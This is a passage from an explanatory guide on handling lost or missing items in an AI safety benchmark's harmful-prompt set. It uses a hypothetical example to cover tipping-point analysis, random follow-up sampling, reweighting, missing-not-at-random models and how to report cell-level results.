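### Tipping points

Instead of choosing limits for the lost items, a builder can work out how bad they would have to be to overturn its conclusion. This is called a tipping-point analysis. To claim a failure rate of no more than *T* for *N* intended items, with *F* failures already observed and *L* items lost, the failure rate among the lost items can be at most

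(*TN* − *F*) ÷ *L*

| Claim about Model A's score for the full plan | Most lost items that could fail | Share of the 160 lost items |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 10% | 17 | 10.6% |
| No more than 15% | 52 | 32.5% |
| No more than 20% | 87 | 54.4% |
| No more than 25% | 122 | 76.3% |

The claim that Model A fails on fewer than 10% of harmful prompts is fragile, even though the published score is 9.8%. If Model A fails on the lost prompts in the two partly filled cells as often as on the surviving prompts in the same cells, they add about 7 failures, one from the 15-year-old and six from the untrained adult. The score would then go over 10% if Model A failed on more than 10 of the chemist's 100 prompts. Model A fails on 15% of the surviving weapons prompts from an untrained adult, so there is little reason to expect it to fail less often with a chemist. It is much safer to claim that the score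 is no more than 25%.

Rankings have tipping points too. Model A failed on 13 more of the surviving prompts than Model B, so their ranking would reverse only if Model B failed on at least 14 more of the lost prompts than Model A.

The builder should choose the threshold before seeing any results, or take it from an existing standard such as a benchmark's grade boundary. Otherwise the builder can pick whichever claim the analysis happens to support.

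### Testing a random sample of the lost items

None of these calculations adds information about how Model A would have responded to the lost items. The builder can get some of that information by writing a random sample of the lost items and running them on Model A, which takes much less work than replacing them all.

The method dates from 1946, and Hansen and Hurwitz's *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (2004) reprints part of the original article. In their example, researchers mail everyone a cheap questionnaire, then pay for personal interviews with a random sample of those who didn't reply. For a prompt set, a generator can do the first round and experts the more expensive second one.

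Suppose experts write a random 40 of the 160 lost items, and Model A responds unsafely to 12 of them, or 30%. At that rate, it would fail on 48 of all 160 lost items, so the estimate for the full plan is

(53 + 48) ÷ 700 = 14.4%

The standard error, if the 700 intended items are treated as a fixed list, is

(160 ÷ 700) × √[(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40) × (1 − 40 ÷ 160)] = 1.4 percentage points

The last bracket reduces the error because the experts have written a quarter of the lost items, leaving only the rest unknown. The 95% interval is about 11.6% to 17.2%, which is much narrower than the worst-case bounds and excludes the published 9.8%. At the same failure rate, the standard error would be 2.2 points for a sample of 20 and 0.8 points for a sample of 80.

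The random selection is essential. If the experts had chosen which 40 to write, the builder would know only that those 40 contain 12 failures and that 120 items are still missing. The bounds would be 9.3% (65 of 700) and 26.4% (185 of 700).

The temptation to choose the easiest items also arises in surveys. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, write that staff chasing missing replies may go for "quick wins" from people similar to those who have already responded. Their research for the US Census Bureau looks at following up a random subsample instead. Giving every missing unit an equal chance of selection is simple and should keep the sampling error low, but it may give too few cases in groups with very low response rates.

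In the example, if each lost item is equally likely to be sampled, the sample will contain on average 25 prompts from the chemist, 10 from the untrained adult and 5 from the 15-year-old. A builder who wants a more precise rate for the chemist could sample more of the chemist's prompts, estimate the rate for each cell separately, and then combine the estimates, weighting each by the number of items lost from that cell.

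The experts also have to write nearly all of the sampled items, and they shouldn't replace unfinished ones with easier items, since the most difficult may again be the most dangerous. Suppose they finish only 36 of the 40, and 12 fail. The other four could all pass or all fail, so the failure rate in the sample is between 30% and 40%. The estimate for the full plan is between 14.4% and 16.7%, before allowing for sampling error.

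*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) reports a large follow-up of this kind. The first survey went to about 165,000 nurses in California and Pennsylvania, and 27% replied in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. Researchers then followed up a random sample of the rest, using payments and a shorter questionnaire, and 91% replied. In California, men made up 6.0% of the first respondents and 10.6% of those in the follow-up, and the combined estimate was 9.4%.

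On some questions, the follow-up didn't improve the estimate. Both groups of nurses in California gave their hospitals an average of 2.18 on a four-point scale. The first survey was already accurate, and the combined estimate had over four times as much error because it gave a lot of weight to a few hundred people. Smith notes that nobody could have known the first survey was accurate without the follow-up.

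A builder may also want to treat its 700 items as a sample from all the prompts it could have planned. Smith's formula for that case gives a standard error of 2.0 points for Model A if the last term divides by *n*³, as Smith's own variance ratio implies. The printed formula divides by *n*² instead, which would give 8.7 points.

If none of 40 sampled prompts gets an unsafe response from Model B, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. Even if 10 of the 160 lost items would fail, a random sample of 40 would miss all 10 about 5% of the time. The builder should therefore report that Model B's score could plausibly be as high as 50 of 700, or 7.1%, alongside the estimate of 5.7%.

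### Reweighting and filling cells with a model

Reweighting and statistical models need no new prompts, but they rely on stronger assumptions. Reweighting assumes that the prompts remaining in each cell represent those lost from it. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), which studies poverty in Australia, calls a similar assumption implausible for voluntary surveys but notes that survey designers usually build it into their weights.

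Reweighting raises Model A's score only to 10%, and it can also make a score less accurate. Suppose the generator refused the untrained adult's more dangerous prompts, and only 6 of the remaining 60 fail. Reweighting then lowers the score from 9.3% to 9.2%, because it gives more weight to a cell where the prompts left are unusually mild.

The chemist's cell is empty, so weighting cannot include it. A builder who wants a failure rate for all 700 items has to predict that cell's rate from the other cells. A common choice is a model without interactions, in which each hazard and each persona raises or lowers the failure rate by a fixed amount.

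| Failure rate of Model A | 15-year-old | Untrained adult | Adult chemist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chemical weapons | 5% | 15% | no prompts |

Moving from fraud to weapons lowers the failure rate by 5 points for the 15-year-old and raises it by 5 points for the untrained adult. A simple additive model that weights the two equally averages these changes to zero. It therefore predicts a 10% failure rate for the chemist's weapons prompts, the same as for the chemist's fraud prompts, but the true rate is 40%.

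The chemist's cell is a concern because expertise might matter more for weapons than for fraud. A model without interactions assumes that expertise has the same effect on both. Its usual 95% interval for the cell, about 1% to 19%, excludes the true rate because it allows for chance variation but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

Adding an interaction term for this cell doesn't help, because the cell has no prompts to estimate it from. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times to reflect uncertainty, has the same weakness if all the imputed values come from a model without interactions.

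Dominitz and Manski call weighting and imputation "useless" when nothing is known about the people who didn't respond. These methods can be useful when the builder has good reason to assume that the missing prompts resemble the observed ones, for instance because a damaged file removed a random part of a cell. *Bounding MrP* suggests using the bounds as a check on such estimates, since wider bounds mean that a single figure depends on stronger assumptions. With bounds 23 points apart, a modelled score of 10% for Model A depends on the statistical model at least as much as on the data.

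### Why the results can't settle whether losses are MNAR

A builder might hope to test whether the losses depended on how the target model would have responded. The surviving results can't settle this. In the untrained adult's weapons cell, Model A gave 9 unsafe and 51 safe responses, and 40 items are missing. At least three explanations fit these figures perfectly:

| Explanation | Planned items that would fail | How many of those survive | How many of the others survive |
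|---|---|---|---|
| Losses unrelated to danger | 15 of 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Dangerous items lost more often | 30 of 100 | 30% | 73% |
| Mild items lost more often | 9 of 100 | 100% | 56% |

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that for any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, there is a model that treats the data as missing at random and fits the observed data exactly as well. The two models differ only in their predictions for the missing values, which nobody can check.

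Software can still report a test of whether cells are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR). Molenberghs and colleagues explain that such a test is valid only if the analyst has already accepted a particular form for the MNAR model, so a reassuring result may come entirely from that choice.

Analysts usually write MNAR models in one of two ways. A selection model starts with the outcome and describes how it affects the chance of loss. In the second explanation, 30% of the planned items would fail and 30% of those survive, so surviving failures make up 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%, of the planned items. A pattern-mixture model starts with whether an item survives and gives the surviving and lost items separate failure rates. Here, 60% of the items survive and 15% of those fail, which again gives 0.60 × 0.15, or 9%. The data contain no information about the failure rate of the lost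 items, which is 52.5% in this model.

Both models describe the same situation, but the pattern-mixture model is easier to discuss with subject experts. A chemist can have a view on whether half of the lost prompts would get a dangerous answer, but few people could say how much an unsafe outcome changes a prompt's chance of surviving. The tipping-point analysis is a simple pattern-mixture model that tries every failure rate for the lost prompts.

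A third approach, the shared-parameter model, assumes that a hidden trait affects both the outcome and whether that outcome is missing. For a prompt, the trait could be a level of technical detail that nobody recorded.

Data can sometimes show that values are not missing at random. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) proves that a test is possible only if at least two variables have missing values. Such a test can refute the assumption that values are missing at random but cannot confirm it.

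If the judge refuses to score some of Model A's responses but scores all of Model B's, the builder can check whether Model B fails more often on the prompts where Model A's verdict is missing than on the rest. Within a single cell, a clear difference would be evidence against random loss. This check isn't available for the 160 items lost during production, because no model has results for them.

### What to publish with the score

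Dominitz and Manski observe that pollsters often mention non-response but quantify only the sampling error, and journalists then repeat that number. A benchmark can have the same problem if its paper discusses missing prompts under "limitations" while the published table gives only the figure 9.8%.

To avoid this, a builder should give every empty cell a code. Statistical agencies already do something similar. Statistics Canada, for example, has different symbols for a true zero, a figure that isn't applicable, one that isn't available, one suppressed for confidentiality and one too unreliable to publish. A prompt set needs a slightly different set of codes.

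| Code | Meaning | What the builder adds |
|---|---|---|
| I | Impossible combination | The contradiction, in one sentence |
| X | Excluded by a law or policy | The rule and the date |
| L | Planned, attempted and lost | The number lost at each stage |
| N | Planned but not attempted | The reason, such as lack of money |
| S | Possible, but a random draw included no items | The sampling rule |

Code L also applies to partly filled cells, because most losses don't empty the whole cell. A softened substitute counts as a lost item even though a prompt exists. The builder plans no items for excluded cells, so these cells stay outside the bounds and belong in the description of what the score doesn't cover.

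For every cell, the builder should publish the number of intended items, retained items, scored responses and unsafe responses, not just totals by hazard and by persona. Some retained items may have no score because the judge refused or the response was empty. Their results are also unknown, so the builder should count them among the lost items when calculating the bounds. A cell with no scored responses should have a blank failure rate, not 0%.

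Filled in for Model A, with invented stages for the losses, the table would look like this:

| Hazard | Persona | Code and losses | Intended | Retained | Scored | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 15-year-old | none | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Fraud | Untrained adult | none | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Fraud | Adult chemist | none | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Minor buying restricted goods | 15-year-old | none | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
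| Minor buying restricted goods | Untrained adult | I: an adult is not a minor | – | – | – | – |
| Minor buying restricted goods | Adult chemist | I: an adult is not a minor | – | – | – | – |
| Chemical weapons | 15-year-old | L: writing 20 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 4 |
| Chemical weapons | Untrained adult | L: writing 25, human review 15 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 9 |
| Chemical weapons | Adult chemist | L: writing 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | – |
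| **Total** | | **160 lost** | **700** | **540** | **540** | **53** |

The text next to the headline score can be short:

> Model A gave unsafe responses to 53 of 540 scored prompts (9.8%). This rate covers six of the seven possible combinations and includes no prompts in which a chemist asks about chemical weapons. We planned 700 prompts and lost 160, all about chemical weapons. The failure rate for the full plan is between 7.6% and 30.4%, and it is above 10% if the model would fail on more than 17 of the lost prompts. Experts later wrote 40 of the lost prompts, chosen at random, and the model failed on 12. This gives an estimate of 14.4% for the full plan, with a standard error of 1.4 points.

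The table's totals exclude the follow-up prompts because each one represents four lost items. Adding them to the 540 as ordinary prompts would give them too little weight and produce a failure rate of 11.2% (65 of 580).

If the builder can't run the follow-up, it drops those two sentences and keeps the rest. The builder could then report that Model A failed on 9.8% of the prompts it received, but not that the model fails on fewer than 10% of the planned prompts, or how it responds to chemists who ask about weapons.
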